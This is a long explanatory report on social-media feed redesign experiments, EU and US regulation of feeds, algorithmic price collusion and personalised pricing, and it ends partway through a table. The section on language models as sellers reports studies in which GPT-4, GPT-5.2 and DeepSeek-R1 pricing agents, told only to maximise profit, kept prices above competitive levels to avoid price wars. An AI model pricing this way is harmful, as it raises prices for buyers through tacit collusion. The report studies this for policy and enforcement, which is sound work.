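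The wording of a survey question affects the answers. Most people rate a post 4 or 5 out of 5, so YouTube has offered mostly positive options, up to "absolutely outstanding", to separate good videos from very good ones. A company can also choose a question because it expects certain answers. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

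Controls have a different weakness, since only a few percent of users touch them. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% hid them if they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden if that was the default. The few who use controls can still help everyone else. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict which posts people would dismiss, and using it in the ranking reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

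A company that dropped engagement from its formula could still lose activity. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. The case for redesign is that ranking by both quality and engagement can keep people longer than ranking by engagement alone. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Facebook's experiment with its quality terms pointed the same way over two years.

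There is less evidence for surveys. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence of this correlation. Companies also have more reason to talk about redesigns that succeeded.

### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested new feed rankings without a platform's permission. The researchers built a browser extension that intercepted the top 30 to 50 items in a person's feed and sent them to a server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X received either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. The researchers chose two of the alternatives themselves and three through a competition.

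| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Political polarisation | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, not significant | Up |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 SD | Up |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Lower, not significant | Up |
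| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value | Lower, not significant | Down |
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible news sources on topics that matched the user's interests | −0.044 SD | Up |

The polarisation index combined how warmly people felt towards each party with how comfortable they would be having friends from the opposing party. Averaged over all five rankings, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the opposing party narrowed by 1.5 points, about as much as it has widened every two and a half years in the United States. Some of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which party activists might not consider an improvement.

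The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If ten outcomes were independent and none had really changed, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test. The polarisation result is more believable than a single positive result out of ten would be, because all five estimates are in the same direction and earlier experiments found effects of similar size. Well-being, news knowledge and support for political violence did not change significantly.

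Time spent on the platforms changed little. On average, people spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can't all be assumed to have already found the best trade-off between business and society. If X's ranking had already maximised time spent, no change to it could have added more. But more time doesn't necessarily bring more revenue, and the team says in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why X differed from the other two.

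However, users liked the new feeds slightly less. A four-question index of their recent experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 SD, mostly because of Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Both added posts from accounts that people didn't follow, which may have displaced posts they valued. The average redesign therefore made users slightly less hostile but, by the standard of reflective judgement, slightly worse off. In the Bluesky experiment, people enjoyed a less extreme feed more, so reducing hostility and improving users' experience don't always conflict.

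Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks the most promising, because it reduced polarisation without significantly worsening the experience users reported. It only reordered what was already in the feed. However, the experiment was too small to show that it was better than the other four. Google's Jigsaw unit, which makes the software that scored the posts, helped fund the tests of this ranking and of Uprank Bridging.

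Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking. The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones. A platform-wide change would also alter what friends share, and might encourage politicians and journalists to write more constructively. But it could also make their writing less constructive, because once reach depends on a compassion score, people will learn to write posts that score well, as they learned to provoke comments on Facebook. Some of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let users of Bluesky and related apps try such feeds.

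### Moving hostile posts down X's feed

A more targeted approach penalises particular posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) is the first version of the X experiment in the previous section. It used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and support for political violence. If a post expressed at least four, the software moved it far down the feed, where a determined reader could still find it. This is like lowering the post's score so much that no number of predicted likes could make up for it.

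The experiment began with three days of normal feeds, followed by seven days with the changes. Among the 727 people in this part of the study, those with the altered feed saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the comparison group. They ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel test with 529 people, adding hostile posts made participants 2.5 points colder. Three-quarters of all participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

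People shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling (by 5.1 and 3.7 points out of 100), but a survey after the experiment found no lasting difference in emotions. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 points here, but the first figure measures a change in the gap between the parties and the second measures a change in warmth towards opponents alone.

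Accounts differ on whether reducing partisan animosity in feeds lowers engagement on X. In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the version published in *Science* in 2025, seems to have changed this conclusion. According to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people whose feeds contained less animosity spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw.

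X would probably lose little engagement by demoting hostile political posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than milder ones. This may not hold more widely, and their week-long study was too short to tell whether people would stay longer on a calmer platform.

### When a recommender learns from the remedy

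Both experiments changed feeds from outside the platforms, so the platforms' own ranking software still determined which content it fetched. A fix inside the platform can have a further effect, because the ranking software trains on how people respond to the fix.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign by one of China's largest short-video apps to get people to put down their phones at night. The app had 28 celebrities record short videos that told viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a week in spring 2022, it added a bonus to the scores of these videos for a random 10% of users between 1 and 5 a.m.:

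score = usual score + b

The bonus ended once a user received one reminder. About 18% of the treated users in the study's sample received at least one, compared with 2% of the others.

Treated users then spent 14.75% more time on the app at night than untreated users, and 2.18% more overall. The increase at night was still 3.6% in the eighth week after the campaign. People who never opened the app at night showed no effect, so the reminders, or something that followed from them, must have caused the increase.

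Luo and colleagues think the app had been showing some users too little celebrity content. A system that rarely shows someone a kind of video gets little evidence about whether they like it, so the mistake can last. The campaign broke this pattern. When some people watched its celebrity videos, the software counted that as interest in entertainment, even though the message was to go to bed. Afterwards their feeds contained more videos about games, anime and celebrities, and fewer about books and news.

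The shifts in the feed were small. Games, for example, rose from 3.92% of recommended videos to about 4.07%, which seems a small change to cause so much extra viewing. People also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category, so the campaign may have changed their interests directly. Luo and colleagues considered whether the videos had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, since advertising could also have lasting effects that spread to related categories. To distinguish advertising from learning by the software, they measured changes in what the app recommended separately from changes in how often people watched the recommendations. They regard the lasting shift in recommendations as direct evidence that the software had learned from the campaign.

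Judged by revealed preference, the app had learned to serve its users better, but it had made a sleep problem worse. The campaign changed which videos people saw for one week but did not change what the software optimized for, so the software treated any sign of interest as a reason to show them more. To avoid this, a platform could keep responses to health messages out of its training data. It would also need to track sleep or night-time use for weeks after the campaign, since this one would have looked like a success if judged by how many people saw the reminders.

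### Recommending jobs by their value to the job seeker

A redesign is more likely to last if it changes what the algorithm optimizes for. Bied, Caillou and colleagues worked with the French public employment service, which sells no advertising, to find a ranking of job vacancies that would leave job seekers best off (*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, 2026).

One existing system ranked vacancies by how well they matched a person's stated preferences, and another by the predicted chance of being hired. Each can fail in an obvious way. The first may recommend wonderful jobs that the person has no hope of getting, while the second may recommend jobs that are easy to get and that nobody wants. Bied and colleagues combine the two in a single value:

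value of seeing a vacancy = p × σ × ln(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

Here p is the chance that an application succeeds. The term Δ is how far the job exceeds the minimum that would make applying worthwhile, given the effort and the risk of rejection. The term σ measures how much personal tastes vary in ways the system can't detect.

In this model, the chance that someone applies depends only on Δ and σ, so two vacancies can attract applications equally often even if one offers a 30% chance of success and the other 10%. The first is worth three times as much to the job seeker, but a system trained to maximise applications would treat them as equal. Maximising engagement again fails to maximise welfare, even though nobody in this model lacks self-control.

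The gap was small. In the first of two randomised trials, job seekers responded better to recommendations based on both their preferences and their chances of being hired than to recommendations based on only one of these. The second trial added two systems, one that predicted applications and one that approximated the formula above. Both did much better than the older systems, especially in clicks and applications. The approximation also beat the system that predicted applications on the researchers' measure of welfare, but by a smaller margin, and came close to the best possible ranking.

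Predicting behaviour can work well when the behaviour requires thought. Applying for a job takes time and risks rejection, so people have better reasons for doing it than for clicking on a video. Staff at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop also found that high-effort actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, predicted retention better than low-effort ones. But effort alone is not a reliable guide, because people also put effort into quarrels, as they did on Facebook.

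The trials compared designs with one another and weren't meant to measure how many more people would find work. The welfare measure also comes from the model, although the model's predictions about who would apply fitted the data well.

### What European regulators want TikTok to change

TikTok has stronger reasons than an employment service to hold people's attention, and the European Commission doubts that the company will change enough on its own. The EU's Digital Services Act, which the Commission enforces, requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

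In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published in February, the European Commission made preliminary objections to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It thought that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. It suggested gradually disabling infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system.

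The Chinese campaign suggests that those breaks should stop the feed, because a reminder that appears as another video gives the software something new to learn from.

TikTok called the European Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to The Journal's *EU tells TikTok it needs to change 'addictive' design*. In Lexology's *tiktok to challenge categorically false dsa addictive design findings*, the lawyer Edward Taelman said the case concerns the core of TikTok's business model, because the Commission is in effect asking for a less attractive app.

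The findings of 6 November 2026 are more specific about the ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which people who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image see more and more of them. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports the Commission's view that the "not interested" button may not be enough to change a feed, because TikTok's algorithm weights viewing time more heavily than users' explicit choices. The Commission proposes that TikTok rely more on those choices, make controls easier to find, test the algorithm regularly, and stop using viewing time as a recommendation signal.

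Ranking videos without viewing time would be a drastic change. TikTok would have to set the weight of viewing time to zero and also remove it from the data used to train its other predictions. Otherwise the software could still use past viewing to predict what someone will like or share.

The proposal has a good argument behind it. A like at least requires a decision, while people can't avoid producing viewing time. On the Chinese app, which works much like TikTok, the feed shows a typical user about 400 videos a day, and each one plays automatically. Staring at a distressing video for 40 seconds signals the system to find more, whether or not the person meant it to.

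But TikTok would have far less information about people who rarely press anything, and their recommendations might become duller or more dependent on what is popular. The change also wouldn't keep everyone out of rabbit holes. The Commission itself lists likes among the signals that lead people into them, and someone with an eating disorder may like every weight-loss video they see. Using viewing time has also helped users in the past. When YouTube began to count it alongside clicks in 2012, clicks fell at first but retention rose, probably because people click on misleading titles but don't keep watching.

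Both sets of findings are preliminary. TikTok told Reuters that the November statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it already gives users direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* notes a third set of findings, from July 2026, on protecting minors, in which the European Commission said TikTok should stop recommending videos by minors to other users through the For You feed.

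If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. That would give TikTok a financial reason to comply only if complying cost less than the fine. For a company that makes a quarter of its sales in Europe, the maximum fine equals 24% of a year's European sales. If a redesign reduced those sales by 10%, the loss would exceed the fine after 2.4 years, so regulators would have to be willing to impose further penalties to keep compliance the cheaper choice.

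### How American law approaches feeds

California limits the data a feed may use more strictly than the Commission does, but only for children. SB 976, a state law passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines this mainly as a feed that uses data about the user or their device to select or order posts. In September 2025 a federal appeals court left most of the law in force while a technology trade group challenged it.

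This removes every prediction about the individual from the ranking formula. A child might instead see the newest posts from accounts they follow. Cunningham and colleagues report that such feeds reduced time on Facebook by about 20% and on Instagram by 10% in the Meta experiment from the previous section, but the feeds also showed people more untrustworthy content. The participants were adults, however, and a child with less reason to open one app may open another instead.

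American courts can also make a harmful design expensive. In 2026, juries found against Meta in cases about harm to young people. Damages give a company a reason to change its product, but let it decide how. It might adjust the ranking, add a warning, check ages more carefully, or treat the payment as a cost of doing business. Large payments may also have little to do with ranking. According to Qazinform, TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, settled a US case for $400 million, but that case was about children's privacy.

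### What would show whether redesign pays for itself

A redesign is affordable without a law if the users it keeps are worth more than the revenue it gives up. Take a platform that earns $50 a year from each user and keeps 80% of its users from one year to the next. Ignoring interest, a user is worth:

yearly revenue / (1 − share of users who stay) = 50 / 0.2 = $250

If a calmer feed reduces yearly revenue per user by 3%, to $48.50, the platform breaks even if the share of users who stay rises by just 0.6 percentage points, to 80.6%.

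No outside experiment so far could have detected a gain that small. By the formula in the previous section, detecting it would take about 70,000 people per feed, followed for at least a year. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge included 9,386 people in total, lasted six months, and measured minutes of use instead of revenue. A large platform could run a big enough test on a fraction of 1% of its users. The test should cover phones as well as computers and include surveys about regret and sleep.

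If the redesigned feed at least broke even, optimists could reasonably expect companies to adopt it. The most likely reason for a company to refuse would be that its teams judge changes by two-week tests, a practice managers could change. If the feed still lost money after two years, as critics expect, better measurement would not be enough, and users would need a law or a platform with another source of income.

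An experiment inside one company would still overstate the revenue platforms would lose under a law. A platform that makes its feed less gripping may lose users' time to a rival that doesn't, but a rule that binds every platform removes much of that loss. Regulators could measure the difference by first introducing a rule such as the ban on viewing time for all video apps in some countries, then comparing the fall in revenue with what a single app loses when it makes the change alone.

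## Do pricing algorithms weaken competition?

The headphone shop in the earlier sections had no rivals, so it could charge $70 for a pair that cost it $40. A rival would normally bring that price down by charging $65 and taking the shop's customers. Pricing algorithms weaken competition when they make undercutting less attractive. They may learn to respond to a price cut with one of their own, or follow a pricing rule that reacts so fast that the rival gains few customers. Rivals may also take pricing advice from the same supplier, which has little reason to encourage them to undercut each other.

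Economists often call all of this algorithmic collusion, but American antitrust law mainly targets agreements. Rivals that each keep prices high without agreeing to do so generally break no law, so whether a high price is legal can depend on how the software arrived at it.

### Two sellers that learn to punish price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning software would learn to charge high prices unaided. The study simulated two sellers of similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing only its own price, is about 1.47. A monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92.

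Each seller uses Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much profit each price is likely to bring in each situation. A situation here is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations, and so 3,375 entries in the table. After each period the software updates one of them:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + 0.95 × best value in the next situation)

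The weight α determines how quickly new experience replaces old. Because of the last term, a price that earns a lot today but leads to a price war gets a low value. The software picks prices at random at first and experiments less over time. It starts with no knowledge of the market, and the two sellers can't communicate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result on a scale from competition to monopoly:

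profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Over 1,000 runs of the main case, the average gain was 85% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. If each seller would earn $100 under competition and $200 under monopoly, a gain of 85% means that each earns $185. The average gain stayed between 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings.

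High profits could be an accident of poor learning, so the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, then let both programs continue. The other seller cut its own price in the next period. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it cut its price to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut. Both sellers then raised their prices gradually, and most returned to their original prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the seller that made it, typically by 3–4%.

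After a small forced price cut, both programs went on to charge even less than the cut price. This makes sense as a punishment, since software drifting back to its usual price wouldn't go lower first. The high prices also largely disappeared when punishment couldn't work. The profit gain fell to 16% when the programs gave much less weight to future profits (a discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95), and it was also small when they had no memory of past prices.

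### Why real markets may be harder to learn

With mid-range settings, the algorithms took 850,000 periods on average to learn. That is more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its price once a day, or about 19 months for one that changes it every minute. Calvano and colleagues deliberately chose algorithms that learn slowly and note that prices began to rise much earlier, but they regard the time scale as an open issue.

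The simulated market is also simple, though the result held in several more complex versions. The profit gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. It was still 71% when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's.

Whether pricing algorithms weaken competition depends on the learning method and the product. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven learning programs in a market for identical goods, where every buyer goes to the cheaper seller. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB, a method that favours options it has tried too rarely to judge, had settled near the competitive price. When both sellers used UCB, prices stayed close to the highest allowed. A regulator therefore can't assume that learning software will or won't collude.

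### Language models as sellers

Language models are already trained, so they avoid the slow start. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in the simulated market used for the Q-learning sellers. In each of 300 periods, each model received up to 100 periods of past prices along with its own sales, profits and notes, then set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

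The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. In one, they repeated that the model shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. In the other, they noted that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and nearly monopoly profits. A shopkeeper could easily write the first version without thinking about competitors.

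The models seem to set high prices partly to avoid price wars. When the researchers replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the model set substantially higher prices. Asking a model whether it would help sellers collude is a poor safeguard, because GPT-4 told a user who asked that it wouldn't.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79. On the scale used for the Q-learning sellers, the profit gain was about 43%, half of theirs, but the models reached it within 300 periods. In the same paper, when GPT-4 sellers with different instructions competed, the one reminded of the benefits of low prices charged less and earned more. A firm that expects its rival to use the other instructions therefore has a reason to choose the more competitive ones. This should reassure regulators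 somewhat, although prices still stayed above the competitive level.

Real sellers differ in more than their instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sellers based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, keeping the basic instructions the same and changing one feature of the market at a time.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
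|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Most kinds of variety help buyers, but a difference in model size doesn't, because the smaller model follows the larger one. Adding a third seller didn't help either. With five sellers the problem almost disappeared, which partly supports the optimists' claim that algorithms threaten competition only where there are few sellers.

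Prices also depend on how a firm connects the model to its shop. Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high, even for identical goods, when they were given every past price and set a new price each period. Models that were given only a summary and updated a range of prices every 25 periods moved towards the competitive level when they competed with each other. An auditor who read only the model's instructions would miss this difference.

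All of these markets are artificial. Firms including the airline Delta and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have begun to use such tools, but nobody has yet shown that language models raised prices in a real market.

### Fast rules that make undercutting pointless

Software can discourage price cuts without learning anything, simply by matching a rival's cuts quickly. Suppose two shops sell the same headphones at $70 and split 60 weekly buyers equally, each making a weekly profit of $900. If one cuts its price to $65 and the other doesn't react, the first shop gets all 70 buyers at that price and makes $1,750 a week. Once the other shop matches the cut, each makes $875, $25 less than before either cut its price.

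| Time until the rival matches the cut | Extra profit before then | How soon later losses cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| One week | $850 | 34 weeks |
| One day | $121 | About 5 weeks |
| One hour | $5 | Less than 2 days |

A shop has almost nothing to gain from cutting a price if a rival's software matches price cuts every hour, and its manager could work this out without any contact with the rival. Price-matching promises in shop windows have a similar effect, but software can match prices on thousands of products at once.

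The economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied this problem using the prices of allergy drugs at five large online retailers. Some retailers could change prices within hours, while others did so once a week. A slow retailer knows that a fast one will undercut whatever price it sets, so it gains little by setting a low price. In their model, this difference in technology raised average prices by about 5% without collusion in the legal sense.

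Firms can also use fast pricing rules to carry out an ordinary price-fixing agreement. In 2016 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to keep to the deal. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) calls this "unambiguously illegal". Firms that use predictable software without an agreement are harder to prosecute, but the CMA can sometimes deal with the problem through a market investigation, which doesn't require proof that the firms reached an understanding.

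### One supplier advising rivals

Many landlords, hotels and petrol stations rent their pricing software from a company that also serves their competitors. *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* (Harrington, 2026) explains why such a company would be unusually good at running a cartel. It can recommend a high price to all its clients, see from their data which ones charge less, and threaten to withdraw the software from those that do.

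The software's real benefits can make it easier to keep rents high. Suppose better forecasts are worth $8,000 a year to a landlord, who could make an extra $6,000 by dropping the software and undercutting the landlords that use it. The landlord keeps the software, and the supplier can raise its recommended rents further, until undercutting them is worth $8,000. In Harrington's model, better software therefore supports a larger markup. This makes it hard for a court to treat good forecasting and collusion as alternatives, since the same product may provide both.

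### Petrol stations in Germany and Brazil

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. A station might adopt software because it already expects higher profits, so the researchers used adoption decisions at brand headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at any one station.

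Margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software only forecast demand better, it should have raised margins at stations without competitors too. Where two stations competed, an earlier draft by Assad and the same co-authors reported a 28% increase if both adopted the software and no change if only one did. For a station with a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would add about 2 cents to the price.

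The pattern is the best field evidence that algorithms can soften competition, but it doesn't show how they do it. Both stations might have had software that learned to punish price cuts, or software that simply matched them quickly. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used the same supplier, a2i Systems, so both stations could also have been following advice from the same company.

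Brazil's competition authority, CADE, studied a single supplier, a startup called Aprix. Aprix combined each client station's costs and sales with prices from thousands of other stations and recommended a price every day. *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (Oliveira Neto, 2026) recounts how Aprix taught station owners about the prisoner's dilemma in its brochure and warned them in webinars that a station that cut prices would provoke retaliation until everyone lost.

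CADE's economists compared Aprix's clients with other stations in the same municipalities from 2015 to 2022. Adoption was associated with price increases of 0.5–0.8% for petrol and 0.7–1.1% for ethanol, or two to three Brazilian cents a litre. The economists called the effect low and warned that the higher prices didn't prove Aprix had caused them. They lacked exact adoption dates, so they treated early 2020 as the start for all clients. Their method also assumes that the two groups' prices would have moved together if no station had adopted Aprix.

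The comparison could also understate the effect. If a client's higher price lets the station across the road charge more, both prices rise and the difference between them stays the same. Averaging over a whole country also mixes places where most stations used Aprix with places where few did, and the German results suggest that the share of stations using such software in an area matters a great deal.

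In April 2026 CADE approved a settlement without deciding whether Aprix had broken the law. Aprix paid about $13,600 and gave CADE its source code. It also agreed for two years to keep clients' data separate, let clients reject its prices, and report whenever its clients made up 20% of a municipal market. The settlement didn't require Aprix to redesign the algorithm.

### When algorithms lower prices

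Sellers on a marketplace often compete for advertising as well as for buyers. If the headphone shop spends $10 on advertisements for each pair it sells, its most profitable price rises from $70 to $75. If rival algorithms learn to bid less for advertisements and the cost falls to $5, that price drops to $72.50. Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman showed in simulations that when shoppers find it hard to search, this saving can outweigh the usual price increase from collusion and leave prices below the competitive level. They also found a pattern in Amazon data that fits this explanation. The sellers are still colluding, but the company that sells the advertisements bears most of the cost.

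Better use of capacity can help buyers too. An empty hotel room earns nothing, so software that detects weak demand early should cut the price sooner. Oliveira Neto cites recent modelling in which sharing information about capacity makes firms compete harder for any given amount of unsold capacity. Firms also have less to gain from coordinating when nearly everything is sold.

A marketplace can change the result through the way it ranks sellers. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest simulated Q-learning sellers on a platform that gave more prominence to those that cut their prices. Such a rule makes undercutting more rewarding, because a small cut can bring in buyers who would otherwise not have seen the product. The rules that worked best took past behaviour into account and didn't treat all sellers alike, so showing the cheapest offer first may not be enough.

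Personalised rankings could have the opposite effect. In Kaye's simulation, they led hotels to raise their prices. A marketplace that profits from higher prices or from advertisements may not choose the ranking that is best for buyers.

### RealPage and American rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Its products drew on confidential lease data from competing landlords. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied the effect of such software on American apartments between 2005 and 2019, and found evidence of both good forecasting and coordination. Rents in buildings that used the software rose more than rents in other buildings when demand was strong, and fell more when demand was weak.

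But the pattern of rents was a better fit for a model in which landlords with the same software maximised their joint profit than for one in which each landlord maximised its own. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that this joint pricing added an average of $25 a month to the rent of about 4.2 million apartments, or roughly $1.3 billion a year. The estimate depends on their model of how tenants choose between buildings. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated a much higher figure, $70 a month.

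How often landlords followed the recommendations became a central dispute. Former employees told the news organisation ProPublica in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90% of them. RealPage has said that its customers accept fewer than half of its recommendations for new leases. The definition of acceptance makes a big difference here. A landlord who gets a recommendation of $2,000 and charges $1,980 has rejected it on a strict count but has still let the software set 99% of the rent. (A later section covers why staff defer to recommendations.)

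The US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords in January 2025. Private plaintiffs had already alleged a price-fixing conspiracy. Harrington notes that the department also claimed that sharing the data was itself an unlawful agreement, a claim that doesn't require proof that landlords agreed on rents.

In November 2025 RealPage accepted a proposed settlement, which included no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. It has these main terms:

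- The software can't use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage can train its models on such data only when the data are at least 12 months old, and can't use them to estimate effects for areas smaller than a state.
- It must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices.
- It must stop surveying landlords for confidential market information, accept a court-appointed monitor, and help the government's case against the landlords.

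Software can still use old data to predict how tenants will react to a rent increase, but such data are nearly useless for checking whether a competitor charged the recommended rent this week. The settlement therefore preserves much of the forecasting while making coordination harder. It doesn't rule out the other ways algorithms can weaken competition, since software that uses only public rents could still match price cuts quickly. In the private cases, landlords including Greystar, the largest American apartment manager, agreed to pay more than $141 million.

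### The Cendyn ruling and newer state laws

Hotel guests have had less success in court than tenants. A group of them sued several Las Vegas hotels and Cendyn, which supplied the hotels' pricing software. A federal judge dismissed the case in May 2024, partly because a supplier can use all its customers' data to improve a product without showing one customer another's data. The guests dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with each other and argued on appeal only that the software licences restrained competition. In August 2025 an appeals court rejected that argument too, because each hotel had bought the software separately and remained free to set its own prices.

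Cendyn and RealPage differ mainly in the use of confidential data. Oliveira Neto describes the work of Herbert Hovenkamp and Thibault Schrepel, who would instead ask who controls the price in practice, whether through delegation, default settings, monitoring or inducements. That test seems better suited to software whose recommendations take effect unless somebody objects, because a landlord who is free to refuse every recommended rent may still almost never do so.

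Two states have since gone further than the courts. New York now bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them, even if it uses only public data. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers all industries. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing anyone to adopt the algorithm's prices, and it makes such cases easier to bring. A broad rule like New York's is simple to enforce, but it may deprive small landlords of forecasts that large ones can produce themselves.

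None of these laws clearly covers independent programs that learn to keep prices high, but prosecutors may still ask what a company knew about its software. "'The model did it' is not compliance," the Justice Department official Daniel Glad said in 2026, in a speech that Fish and colleagues quote.

### Telling coordination from better forecasting

Both explanations predict that a firm's profits will rise when it adopts pricing software, so comparing profits before and after adoption does little to show which is right. Their predictions differ about what happens elsewhere.

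| Evidence | If the software only forecasts better | If it coordinates prices |
|---|---|---|
| Users' average prices as more rivals adopt it | Little change | Prices rise |
| Margins of sellers without rivals | Rise too | Little change |
| Weak demand | Prices fall and fewer rooms stay empty | Prices stay high and more rooms stay empty |
| A rival's brief price cut | A modest response that ends soon after the cut | A deeper cut that outlasts the rival's |

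Harrington proposes the first of these as a test for an unlawful agreement. He also suggests auditing the algorithm to see whether its prices rise with adoption across many levels of demand. The audit is more convincing but requires access to the software, which plaintiffs normally get only once a case is well under way. An auditor could run the last test in the table on a copy of the software, as Calvano and colleagues did with their simulated sellers. Neither approach can prove that people made an agreement, because programs that learned to punish price cuts would produce much the same results.

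To test whether pricing algorithms weaken competition, researchers would need adoption dates, recommended and final prices, and the number of units sold or left empty. Few of these are public. Even with all this data, researchers might not be able to tell whether the software raised prices, because landlords might buy it in cities where rents are already climbing. A change that landlords didn't choose would make a better test. When RealPage bought a competing product, Lease Rent Options, in 2017, many landlords ended up with the same supplier as their rivals without having switched.

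The settlement could provide another test. If RealPage's access to fresh confidential data was keeping rents up, ending that access should lower rents at its clients' buildings relative to those at other buildings, especially in cities where many landlords use the software. If the data only improved RealPage's forecasts, rents at its clients' buildings should become less responsive to local demand but not fall overall.

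## Do personalised prices leave customers worse off?

Personalised prices let a seller charge some customers more and others less, even when its rivals compete hard. Whether customers lose as a group depends largely on whether a single price would have kept some of them from buying.

### When personal prices help and when they hurt

Suppose a shop sells a phone case that costs it $2. Ruth would pay up to $10 for it and Sam up to $5. If the shop has to charge them the same price, it charges $10 and sells only to Ruth, because that makes a profit of $8, compared with $6 from selling to both at $5. If it can charge Ruth $9 and Sam $4, both buy and the shop makes a profit of $9, so all three are better off.

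Now suppose Sam would pay $7. The best common price is $7, which earns the shop $10 and leaves Ruth with a gain of $3. With personal prices of $10 and $7, the shop earns $13 and the customers gain nothing.

| Sam would pay | Prices for Ruth and Sam | Shop's profit | Ruth's gain | Sam's gain |
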